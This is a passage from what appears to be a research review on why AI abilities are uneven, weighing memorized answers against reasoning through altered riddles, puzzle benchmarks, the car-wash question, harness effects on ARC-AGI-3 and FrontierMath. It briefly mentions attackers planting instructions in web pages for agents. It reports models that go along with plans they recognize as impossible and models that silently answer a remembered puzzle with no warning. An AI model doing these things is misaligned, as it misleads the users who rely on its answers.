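Malek and colleagues conclude that memorization is also part of the reason models do well on the hard originals. Their control can't show this, because it rewords only the easy versions. Testing it would require a fourth version that puts the hard logic in a new setting, such as 29 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 33 Chelsea fans. A model that solved the chameleon puzzle but failed the football version probably relied on memory to solve the original. Beyer and Reed (2025) built a similar test, Mystery-Zebra, which disguises the wording of two logic-grid puzzles that are common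 online.

### Riddles with the trick removed

In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to solve. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made 30 pairs like this, each with a real riddle and an altered version that can be answered by reading it literally. They gave every question to nine models ten times, and 100 adults each answered three real riddles and three altered ones.

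The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% of the real ones. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick or hidden meaning.

The human scores show that the altered questions were not inherently confusing, but they are a less suitable baseline for the original riddles. The researchers excluded any answer where the participant already knew the riddle, only 8 of 600, so the people were solving riddles that were new to them. The models had probably read most of those riddles many times. People who know the originals by heart would be a closer comparison, and they might also answer too quickly when a word has changed.

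Fascendini and colleagues cite research showing that children, too, often overuse a newly learned strategy before they learn when it applies. A child who does this can still reason, and the same could be true of a model. The errors show that a familiar form can lead a model to the wrong strategy, but they don't show that the model is unable to reason.

### Reciting a riddle and answering it

Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorized the riddles. They gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. They chose 40% because a shorter opening might not identify the riddle, and a longer one would leave little except a stock ending such as "How is that possible?" They scored the overlap between the continuation and the true text from 0 to 1 and counted 0.8 or more as near-verbatim. All nine models could recite the echo riddle, which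 begins "I speak without a mouth", but there were other riddles that none of them could recite.

| | Real riddles recited near-verbatim | Correct on real riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
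| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| People | – | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Models that recited more riddles also answered more real riddles correctly. That is weak evidence of retrieval, because a stronger model could be better at both. The researchers also made a more useful comparison, across individual riddles, by estimating how the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) changed with how well a model could recite the original. With each standard deviation of better recall, the odds rose by 43% on the real riddle and fell by 24% on its altered version.

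The researchers found that better recall of a riddle went with higher accuracy on the real version and lower accuracy on the altered one. We would expect this if the models were relying on a stored answer, which helps with the real riddle and hurts when it no longer fits. If well-known riddles were simply easier to understand, better recall should go with higher accuracy on both versions.

But the effect is modest. Starting from the average scores, improving recall by one standard deviation would raise accuracy on a real riddle from about 85% to 89% and lower it on the altered version from about 51% to 44%. Even with recall two standard deviations below average, predicted accuracy on altered riddles is about 64%, compared with the average of 85% on real ones. Either the test misses some memories, since a model may have memorized the answer to a riddle without being able to recite it, or the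 general form of a riddle is enough to make models give a trick answer.

Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but its accuracy fell by only 10 points on the altered versions, compared with 63 for Claude Opus 4.6. A model can therefore memorize a riddle and still detect that it has been changed. The study does not explain how Gemini does this. Its developers may have trained it on similar puzzles, since Malek and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, had published their altered puzzles the year before.

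Another possible explanation is that Gemini used extended thinking. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model did, but they describe switching it off only for Qwen3.5 and leaving the other models at their default settings. If Gemini's defaults allowed some thinking, that could explain part of its advantage, but not all of it, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also ran at its defaults and answered only 47% of the altered riddles correctly.

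### Stored answers in Phantom Recall

In *Phantom Recall* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues collected 25 classic puzzles and wrote 149 altered versions with different answers. The leading models solved nearly all of the classics. Human graders found that o3 solved 59.7% of the altered versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

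In some wrong answers, a model gets the facts wrong in a way that supports the familiar conclusion. In one classic puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room on fire, a room of armed killers and a room of lions that have not eaten for three years. He should pick the lions, because they must be dead. When the three years were changed to three days, one model still chose the lions and claimed that lions can't survive that long without food or water.

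This set gives weaker evidence about memorization than the other two. It has no reworded controls, so a model may have failed some of the altered puzzles because their logic was too hard. Some of the official answers are also debatable. One altered puzzle asks how a dog crossed a river on a hot, rainy day without a bridge and without wetting its fur, and the only answer the researchers accept is that the dog is bald. A model could miss this new trick without recalling a memorized answer.

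### Typing errors and trick questions

A model might also recognize the original and decide that the user has misquoted it. *Phantom Recall* includes a puzzle about three ants at the corners of a triangle. In the classic version, each ant picks a direction at random and walks along the edge, and the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the chance is 0. One model wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", and answered 3/4.

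That guess is reasonable, because many people who type a nearly correct version of a famous puzzle probably do want the answer to the famous one. The reworded control can't rule out this explanation. It shows that recognizing the famous puzzle causes errors, but a model has to recognize the puzzle both to retrieve its answer and to correct a supposed mistake in it.

The written solution can help distinguish correction from retrieval. If it includes a note that the question is being corrected, the model has detected the change, and the user can object. Malek and colleagues found that solutions copied from an original sometimes contained no mention of any difference. The model may still have silently corrected the question in those cases, but that would be hard to distinguish from retrieval, and it would leave the user with a wrong answer and no warning.

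A related objection is that many of the altered riddles still end with "How is that possible?", which suggests that something needs explaining. Such questions on the internet nearly always contain a trick, so it is reasonable for a model trained on them to look for one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the label makes no difference, because the models still fail to check whether the content calls for a trick.

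Their reply fairly describes what the models did, but it is less convincing as evidence of what the models can do, partly because the people had more information. Each participant answered a mixture of real and altered riddles and could notice that some had no trick. The models received each question separately, with an instruction to give one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation.

Telling models to read a problem literally prevents some errors but leaves most in place, which suggests that expectations are not the main problem. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote a prompt that told models to read the problem twice, avoid memorized solutions and not assume a "standard" interpretation. It raised the accuracy of five small open models by 4.7 to 10.1 points, and the researchers report a gain of about 10% for the commercial models. The best of the five, a version of Qwen, rose from 49.7%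 to 56.4%. In small models, many of the remaining errors may come from weak reasoning and have nothing to do with the famous originals.

### Earlier tests and their successors

Researchers were testing models on altered versions of familiar problems before reasoning models existed, so the results from 2023 and 2024 describe older models. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) kept the tasks familiar but changed the rules. In base 9, for example, 27 + 62 is 100, not 89. The researchers used simpler questions to check that GPT-4 understood the new rule, but it was still much less accurate in base 9 than in ordinary arithmetic. Base 9 is harder for people too, so some drop would be expected even from a system that does real arithmetic but has had little practice in that base.

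*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was probable English and 13% of the time when it was improbable, although the decoding steps are the same. The same research group later found that o1 was much more accurate on tasks like these but still did better when the answer was probable.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned school mathematics problems into templates so that researchers could change the names and numbers. They also added irrelevant details. One problem about counting kiwis mentioned that five of them were a bit smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total. Such details reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

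A similar test from the following year found much smaller drops in the leading models. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, added unrelated sentences to problems from the same collection. When one added sentence contained numbers, o3's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.7%. With twice as many added sentences as original ones, it was 93.9%. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, fell from 63.5% to 12.0% under the same conditions. The two tests are not equivalent, because an unrelated sentence is easier to ignore than a remark about the size of the kiwis.

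Sun and colleagues also deleted the final question from each problem and counted how often models still gave the expected answer, which o3 did 35.2% of the time. They suggest the models may have memorized the problems, and found that some solutions followed exactly the same steps as when the question was included. However, the missing question is often easy to guess. One problem gives the purchase price of a house, the cost of repairs and the increase in value, and most readers would assume it asks for the profit.

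Some newer models still struggle with simpler changes. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina, 2026) uses short problems about how many brothers and sisters someone has, and varies only the numbers. Reasoning models did clearly better than earlier ones, but their accuracy still fluctuated strongly between versions of equal difficulty. This is hard to explain by either a simple template theory or general reasoning, since neither predicts that the numbers should matter.

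### Whether longer thinking closes the gap

If a model starts by recalling an answer, thinking should reduce these errors by giving it time to check. Reasoning models do get the best results on altered puzzles. On the 64 puzzles in the study by Malek and colleagues, o3 scored 75% on the altered versions and 73% on the originals. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, a blog post by chorrocks, reports that four GPT models with thinking disabled gave the same wrong answer to the car-wash question, word for word. This looks more like a stock response than four separate attempts to solve the problem.

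In *Phantom Recall*, the thinking models beat the non-thinking ones from the same companies by 30 points at OpenAI, 10 at Google and 8 at Anthropic. Some of that lead may have other causes, because the comparisons are between different models, such as o3 and GPT-4o. The thinking models also didn't do better on every puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 33 altered puzzles that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed, but Flash solved 18 that Pro missed.

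The most closely matched pair of models in the study by Malek and colleagues suggests the opposite. Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version did about equally well on the original puzzles, scoring 67% and 66%. On the altered puzzles, the Thinking version scored 36% and Flash scored 53%. On the reworded controls, they scored 48% and 70%. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to catch a mistake, but also more chances to reconstruct the complicated solution it remembers. The Thinking version's low score on the controls suggests that it overcomplicated easy problems whether or not it recognized them.

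Running the same altered puzzles and controls on one model, with thinking on and then off, would give a clear answer for the models of late 2026. The alterations would have to be new, because the published ones may now be in the training data.

*Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the role of memory in late-2026 models by comparing their scores on old and new puzzles from a website where hobbyists set puzzles for one another. All nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, did worse on puzzles posted from May 2026 onwards than on those from 2020 or earlier, even with reasoning enabled. The drop was 6 points for Claude Opus 5.5, 10 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 24 for Grok 4.7. The study used no altered puzzles, so its results don't show whether the gap between original and altered puzzles has closed.

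Either memorization of the older puzzles or greater difficulty in the recent ones could explain this pattern. The recent group contains only 56 puzzles, and only three of the drops are more than twice their standard error. Two of those three are for models whose training data extend to June 2026, so these models may have already seen the recent puzzles. The third is for Claude Sonnet 5, which fell from 54.9% to 36.5%. Six of the nine models also did better on puzzles from 2021 to April 2026 than on the oldest ones, even though the oldest have had the most time to spread across the web.

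A smaller experiment in the same study tested memory more directly. Sharma and colleagues gave models 100 puzzles that depend on a picture, but withheld the picture. A model that had memorized an old puzzle and its answer could often have answered anyway, so it should have done better on old puzzles than on new ones. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 25.5% of the puzzles from 2020 or earlier and 31.6% of those posted after its training data ended. The difference could easily be chance, since there were only 49 old puzzles and 20 new ones, but there is no sign that the model was reciting old answers.

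## Causes of unevenness other than retrieval

A model that answers a hard question but fails an easier one has not necessarily recalled the hard answer from memory. The easier question may be presented in a form that hides information the model needs, that kind of task may have been missing from its training, or a detail in the wording may suggest the wrong answer. In principle, experiments can distinguish each of these causes from retrieval, but researchers have run only some of those experiments.

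### Letters hidden inside tokens

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a number. For a long time, models answered that "strawberry" contains two r's. According to an anonymous wiki page on jagged intelligence, they received the word as "str" and "awberry". The numbers for those two tokens do not show how many r's each contains. To count letters, a model has to remember each token's spelling, which it must learn from other text, whereas a person can see the letters.

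Adding spaces between the letters would test this explanation, because each letter then usually becomes its own token. The test should use invented words, such as "frorbelir", because "strawberry" is now too well known to be a fair test. If a model miscounts the r's in "frorbelir" but counts them correctly in "f r o r b e l i r", the token format caused the error. Stored answers could not explain the difference, because the model would have none for either version.

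Images may cause similar problems. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, gave an example in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. She said the best models of 2024 answered about half the questions on a PhD-level science test but struggled to say whether two drawn lines crossed once or twice. Describing the same lines by their coordinates would show whether those models had trouble with the geometry or only with reading the picture.

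### What training rewards

Andrej Karpathy argues that AI abilities are jagged because they peak where a program can check the results. In a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes, he argued that a model can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic score for each one. In a passage that MarketNews reprints, he wrote that abilities a model can't practise this way have to come from generalization or from weaker methods such as imitation, and he attributed the jagged frontier to this difference. His review of 2025, which Weichart (2026) reposted in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, describes models as "spiking" in ability near verifiable domains.

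If Karpathy is right, a model's strongest abilities do not have to come from stored answers. Another part of the review, quoted by Willison (2025), describes how models trained on mathematics and code puzzles develop their own strategies, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

An example Karpathy gave in 2026 is weak evidence about the abilities of any one model, because it compares two different models. In the example, reported in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, OpenAI's free voice mode fumbled simple questions, while its most expensive coding model could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base. Karpathy called the voice mode "slightly orphaned", so part of the contrast is between an old product and a new one.

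Strong results in mathematics and programming can't distinguish this explanation from retrieval either, because the web is full of worked solutions in both subjects. A better experiment would use several invented families of puzzles that a program can grade. Researchers would reward a model for solving puzzles from half of the families, then test it on new puzzles from all of them. Stored answers would not help with the new puzzles, so improvement limited to the rewarded families would show that the training had taught something more general than answers. Some of the new puzzles would also have to require different logic, to rule out templates.

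The car-wash question complicates Karpathy's explanation. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach presents it as an example of what happens outside verifiable domains, but a program could easily check whether a model answers "walk" or "drive". Performance probably depends on whether developers have built exercises of that kind, not on whether they could. According to an anonymous set of notes on his views, Karpathy has also pointed to the developers' choice of data. He said GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5 largely because someone at OpenAI had added a lot of chess data, although the improvement looked like an effect of greater scale.

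*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) estimated how much individual pretraining documents had influenced the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For simple mathematical problems, the most influential documents usually did not contain the answer. Many of them demonstrated a method, in formulas or code, and the same documents tended to influence different problems of the same type.

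This is evidence against verbatim recall in mathematics, at least for those models and problems. It does not rule out templates, since a model could learn a template from a document that demonstrates a method. It also suggests that abilities are uneven partly because people write down the methods for some tasks far more often than for others.

### Tasks that are hard to hand over

In her talk, Toner listed four differences between tasks that could keep AI abilities uneven. One is verifiability, which she extended to everyday work such as planning a child's summer. Comparing camps, dates, reviews and friends' plans does not take great intellect, but success at it is difficult to turn into a reward signal.

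Tasks also differ in how much of the necessary information can be put into text. A programmer can paste a code base into a model's input. A colleague of Toner's who manages grants at Georgetown has to use several awkward financial portals and know which guidance documents are out of date and whom to call for an exception. A model without that knowledge would fail whether it relied on retrieval or reasoned well.

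A useful comparison would be an experienced administrator who had just joined Georgetown and received only the documents the model received. If the administrator also failed, the missing information would be the likely cause. If the administrator succeeded, researchers would have to look for the cause in the model.

Adversaries also make some tasks harder. An agent that reads web pages may come across instructions planted by an attacker, whereas a scientist using a model for research is not trying to trick it. Toner noted that military users face opponents with every reason to make a system fail. Running the same task with and without an attacker would measure this effect directly and show whether a model that fails under attack can otherwise do the task.

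Her fourth difference is between cognitive and physical work. Automated laboratories can already mix and test some materials, but Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his equipment, works out why they don't fit, and builds new ones. She doubted that an AI system without decades of hands-on experience could advise him as well as a senior colleague could over a video call. Much of that experience may never have been written down, and if so, an AI system could not gain it by memorizing text or by learning a procedure from text.

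Even work done entirely on a computer can depend on skills that seem physical. In an online experiment called AI Village, a Gemini model sold T-shirts and then blogged that technical bugs, including an unresponsive publish button, had held it back. According to an editor's note that Toner described, nearly all of these problems were Gemini's failures to click in the right place. A score for running the shop would have reflected both its commercial judgment and its ability to use a mouse.

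### The car-wash question

The models that recommended walking to the car wash had all the information they needed. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the question twenty times under each of six sets of instructions, with the car wash 100 metres away.

| Instructions given before the question | Answers recommending driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
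| Role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Role and four-step template | 17 of 20 |
| Role, template and facts about the user | 19 of 20 |
| Role, template, facts and further background | 20 of 20 |

The template required the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. It did not mention cars or state what the task was. The facts about the user included the car, a Honda Civic parked in the driveway at home, but they helped much less. A gap of 17 against 6 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

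According to Jo, the template works by making the model write down the goal before it chooses an action. In all 17 correct answers, the task step was about getting the car to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones it was about the person. That fits the explanation, although a model already likely to recommend driving might also describe the task that way. Chance could easily produce the smaller increases in the table, from 17 to 19 to 20.

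These results are hard to explain as recall of a famous answer. This version of Claude dates from September 2025, and the question did not spread online until the following February. The model may still have learned from many conversations about short trips that walking is sensible. About 70% of the wrong answers were based on distance, and another 20% added reasons such as saving fuel. Roughly 10% mentioned that the car had to be there but still recommended walking.

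A defender of the retrieval account could call "walk if it's close" a stored template, but changing the wording can still help separate recall from cue-following. If the errors come from resemblance to a particular stored question, less familiar wording should reduce them, as it did for the altered puzzles. If they come from a misleading cue, adding more such cues should increase errors, even when this makes the question less familiar.

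Wu and colleagues found the second pattern in their 1,145 questions about impossible plans, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The more irrelevant numbers a question contained, the less often models objected to the plan. This supports the explanation based on cues, but the questions with more numbers may have been harder in other ways. A clearer test would change only the distance in two otherwise similar questions, one about washing a car and one about buying coffee. As the distance increased, a model that follows the cue would become more likely to choose driving in both, while a model that works out what each trip requires would do so only for the coffee.

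In an older example, models said that 9.11 was larger than 9.9, and a misleading cue may have been involved there too. According to the same anonymous wiki page, the models' internal activity apparently included patterns associated with Bible verses. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9, so the models may have applied the wrong numbering system.

### Knowing a fact and using it

A model can recognize a problem with a plan and still go along with it. On Wu and colleagues' questions, GLM-5.1 avoided the trap 27.1% of the time, but in another 44.0% of cases it recognized the problem and went along with the plan anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same in 13.5% of cases. Wu and colleagues also report that GLM-5.1 complied in 86.2% of the cases where it had recognized the trap, but that calculation leaves out the cases where it then refused.

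Wu and colleagues then retested four models on the traps that each model had noticed but gone along with. When the researchers pointed out the trap, or asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, each model gave a sound answer in more than 90% of cases. The researchers conclude that the models have the necessary common sense but that the original question suppresses it. The evidence supports this only for traps that the models had noticed. The researchers did not retest the cases where a model had shown no sign of noticing, which are the cases where the knowledge is most likely to be missing.

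A general instruction to check first whether a plan was feasible also helped, improving results on the full set of questions for both models that received it. It worked better than requiring an explicit verdict on feasibility before the answer. Wu and colleagues suggest that a rigid format can produce a perfunctory verdict that doesn't affect the rest of the answer.

Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, includes an example of a model reaching the right answer only after giving the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had instructions that favoured leading with a direct answer. It began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the template, and ended by telling the user to drive. Jo argues that such instructions caused the poor results with long prompts by making the model commit to an answer before it reasoned. But the long and short prompts differed in many other ways,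 and Jo did not test the effect of answering first on its own.

In a further check with only the short template, the newer model, Sonnet 4.6, recommended driving in all 100 trials, compared with 85% for the older model. Jo attributes the rise to a more capable model making better use of the template. However, the follow-up has no trials without instructions, so Sonnet 4.6 might have answered correctly without any template.

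### Two scores for the same model

The way a test is run can affect a model's score more than the content of the questions. ARC-AGI-3, the set of video games without instructions, requires a program called a harness to pass information between the game and the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses, published on the same day in September 2026.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
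|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter instead kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long histories. With that memory, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than its best result with the Standard harness. The memory also made the runs cheaper.

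OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presented the 99.9% score as evidence that the model "saturates" the benchmark. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared this score with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The older score came from the Standard harness, so the difference reflected both an improvement in the model and a change in the test.

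OpenAI had already measured the effect of memory on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game repeatedly. Keeping its reasoning and summarizing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show the same kind of effect.

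These results weaken one argument that retrieval explains the unevenness. Chollet said that models were lost in the games because they depended on memorization, but some of their failures came from losing track of what they had just worked out. Neither harness supplied solutions, so the higher scores can't have come from new stored answers. But comparing harnesses can't rule out that training on similar games helped.

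Token format probably doesn't explain the low scores. OpenAI notes that its tokenizer turns nearly every character of the game grids into a separate token, so the cells are not hidden from the model the way letters in a word are.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does in a particular situation. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to AI in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), arguing that a machine's failure may reflect the test conditions rather than a lack of ability, and that fair comparisons should put people and machines under similar constraints.

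By that measure, the Standard harness may have understated Astra's competence. A person playing an unfamiliar game remembers the plan behind the last move without writing it down, and letting a model keep its reasoning gives it the same ability.

One could reply that an ability that appears only with help is not robust. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness partly because it believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The reply is stronger for the car-wash question, because people do not need a template to remember the car, and a user who asks a simple question will not usually provide one. A model that answers "walk" has failed that user, even if it would have answered correctly with a better prompt.

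How much a model's success with help shows about its competence depends on what the help contains. Retained reasoning contains only what the model produced itself, so success with it is good evidence of competence. A general reminder to check the goal doesn't contain the answer, but it helps the model decide what to think about. Pointing out that the car must be at the car wash gives the answer away, so a correct reply then shows little more than that the model can follow the explanation.

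Researchers can measure robustness separately by choosing a range of reasonable prompts in advance and reporting the scores for all of them. A model that solves a task with one prompt in ten probably has some version of the ability, but one too unreliable to depend on. Retrieval alone would not produce this pattern unless the successful prompts resembled stored examples more closely than the others did.

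### A theory of uneven training

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, give a mathematical version of the idea that training favours some abilities over others. At each step, training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error. The gradient $g$ gives the direction of that adjustment, apart from its sign. For each ability $i$, there is also a direction $\nabla C_i$ that would improve it fastest. The more the two directions overlap, the more the step improves that ability. Its share of the training step is

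$$E_i = \frac{|\langle \nabla C_i, g \rangle|}{\sum_j |\langle \nabla C_j, g \rangle|}$$

where the angle brackets measure overlap. If the overlap is 9 for programming and 1 for planning, programming gets 90% of the step. When the same imbalance persists through training, programming improves much more. Shu and Wei measure unevenness as the variance of these improvements, without any comparison with people, so their measure is different from the index $J$ of Morris and colleagues.

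Some abilities support each other, so training on one can also improve another. Where that does not happen, the theory implies that a larger model trained towards the same narrow goal will improve but remain uneven. Adding a separate training goal for a neglected ability should help it catch up. Shu and Wei also predict that early imbalance in training will forecast later unevenness better than model size does.

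They have not tested any of these predictions, and their main theorem is weaker than it appears. According to the theorem, uneven cumulative training guarantees a minimum amount of unevenness in the improvements, apart from small errors. But suppose that two units of training are each split 80 to 20 between programming and planning, and a third is split 20 to 80. Programming has then received 1.8 units in total and planning 1.2. If the last unit is twice as effective as the others, which the assumptions allow, both abilities improve equally, by exactly 2. The conclusion holds when the shares stay constant throughout training.

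The theory also assumes that no step makes any ability worse, and it depends on how researchers divide a model's behaviour into abilities. It could be true even if models rely on retrieval, because it describes how much training each ability receives, and a heavily trained ability could still consist of stored templates.

### An experiment with small networks

In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small networks on a task whose every step is known. The networks saw a series of boards, each with numbers placed in five slots. Only the total in the first slot mattered. A high total turned a hidden switch on, a low total turned it off, and a total in between left it unchanged. The position of the switch set the odds for the next board, which the network had to predict.

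The networks learned the parts of the task unevenly. After training, a simple classifier could read the first slot's total from a network's internal state on 97–98% of test boards. For the other four slots, which the prediction did not require, its accuracy fell from 24–37% before training to 5–10%. In a variant where the prediction could depend on any slot, the classifier could read all five totals after training.

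The networks' average error was less than a thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos set, yet they failed badly on some specially constructed series. On a scale from 0 to 1, the worst errors were about 0.25, the same as the difference between the correct predictions with the switch on and off. At those points, the networks were predicting roughly as if the switch were in the wrong position. In a later version of the experiment, most errors about individual boards occurred near the totals where one category changes to another.

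Other experiments changed one factor at a time. Networks given the exact totals with a separate input for each possible value misread 0, 0 and 2 of the 24,435 boards in three runs, while networks given the same totals as fractions misread 317, 121 and 10. This is a small-scale parallel to tokenization, because only the format of the information changed.

Some networks had learned to calculate the totals fairly accurately, but their predictions didn't use the results, and they got 331, 725 and 637 boards wrong. Connecting the calculation to the predictions reduced the errors to 117, 43 and 39. The training data were the same in both conditions, so gaps in coverage, which cause unevenness in Gans's model, can't explain the improvement by themselves.

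Further training could also destroy an ability. Tsiokos started with networks that calculated the totals correctly for all 1,555 possible sequences of numbers in a slot, then trained them only on prediction. After a single update with a standard training method, the networks were correct on 393, 5 and 518 of them. When Tsiokos kept the prediction training from changing the part that calculated the totals, that part stayed correct on all 1,555.

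This is a single-author preprint about networks with around 40,000 parameters, and each condition had only three runs. Some networks still made errors after receiving the exact totals, and Tsiokos could not explain why. To repeat the experiment in a language model, researchers would need tasks whose intermediate steps they already know, so that they could check whether the model calculates each step, uses the result and keeps the ability after further training.

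## New problems solved and scores that rise together

A model can't copy a proof that nobody has written, so success on unsolved problems is the most direct evidence for the general-reasoning account. Most of that evidence comes from mathematics, where a computer can check a finished proof. A second argument is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as we would expect if they drew on a shared ability.

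### Problems with unpublished answers

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its hardest level, Tier 4, began as 50 research-level problems that were written by professional mathematicians and can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The mathematicians know the answers, but Epoch keeps almost all of the problems private.

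When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, GPT-5.2 Pro 31% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, two of them public, according to the unofficial reference site systems-analysis.ru. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That score is equivalent to solving 40 of the 41 private problems.

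Contamination is an obvious worry, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to many of the problems. On the original Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%. If leaked solutions had driven the scores, the models should have done better on the problems OpenAI had. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did slightly better on the problems OpenAI had, 52% against 42%, but Epoch found neither this gap nor the model's Tier 4 gap statistically significant.

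Even when a problem's answer is unpublished, a model may solve it by finding published methods. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work, according to an Epoch post quoted in longform.social's *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026). In an earlier comparison, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model did. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* says this was likely because ChatGPT Agent was the only model with web search.

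### Sixty-eight open problems

Problems that nobody has solved make a stricter test, if they really are unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *AI and Math State of the Art* recounts that GPT-5 had found ten existing papers, which the website listing the problems as open had missed.

Thomas Bloom, who runs that website, later chose 68 open conjectures for a controlled test. He looked for problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques.

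Models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had no human help or internet access but could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

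With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five problems, three more than before. One of those three concerns sets of numbers, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The set 3, 5, 6, 7 has the same property and a smaller largest number. Erdős asked how small the largest number can be, and conjectured that with $n$ numbers it must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. In the best construction previously known, it was about $0.22 \times 2^n$. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as we like, which settled a question from 1931.

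The Lean check makes errors in these proofs very unlikely, and Bloom reviewed or selected the formal statements to make sure they expressed the right conjectures. By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a large release from OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch also notes that the training data of every model it had tested ended in June or earlier, before any of the solutions existed.

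### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

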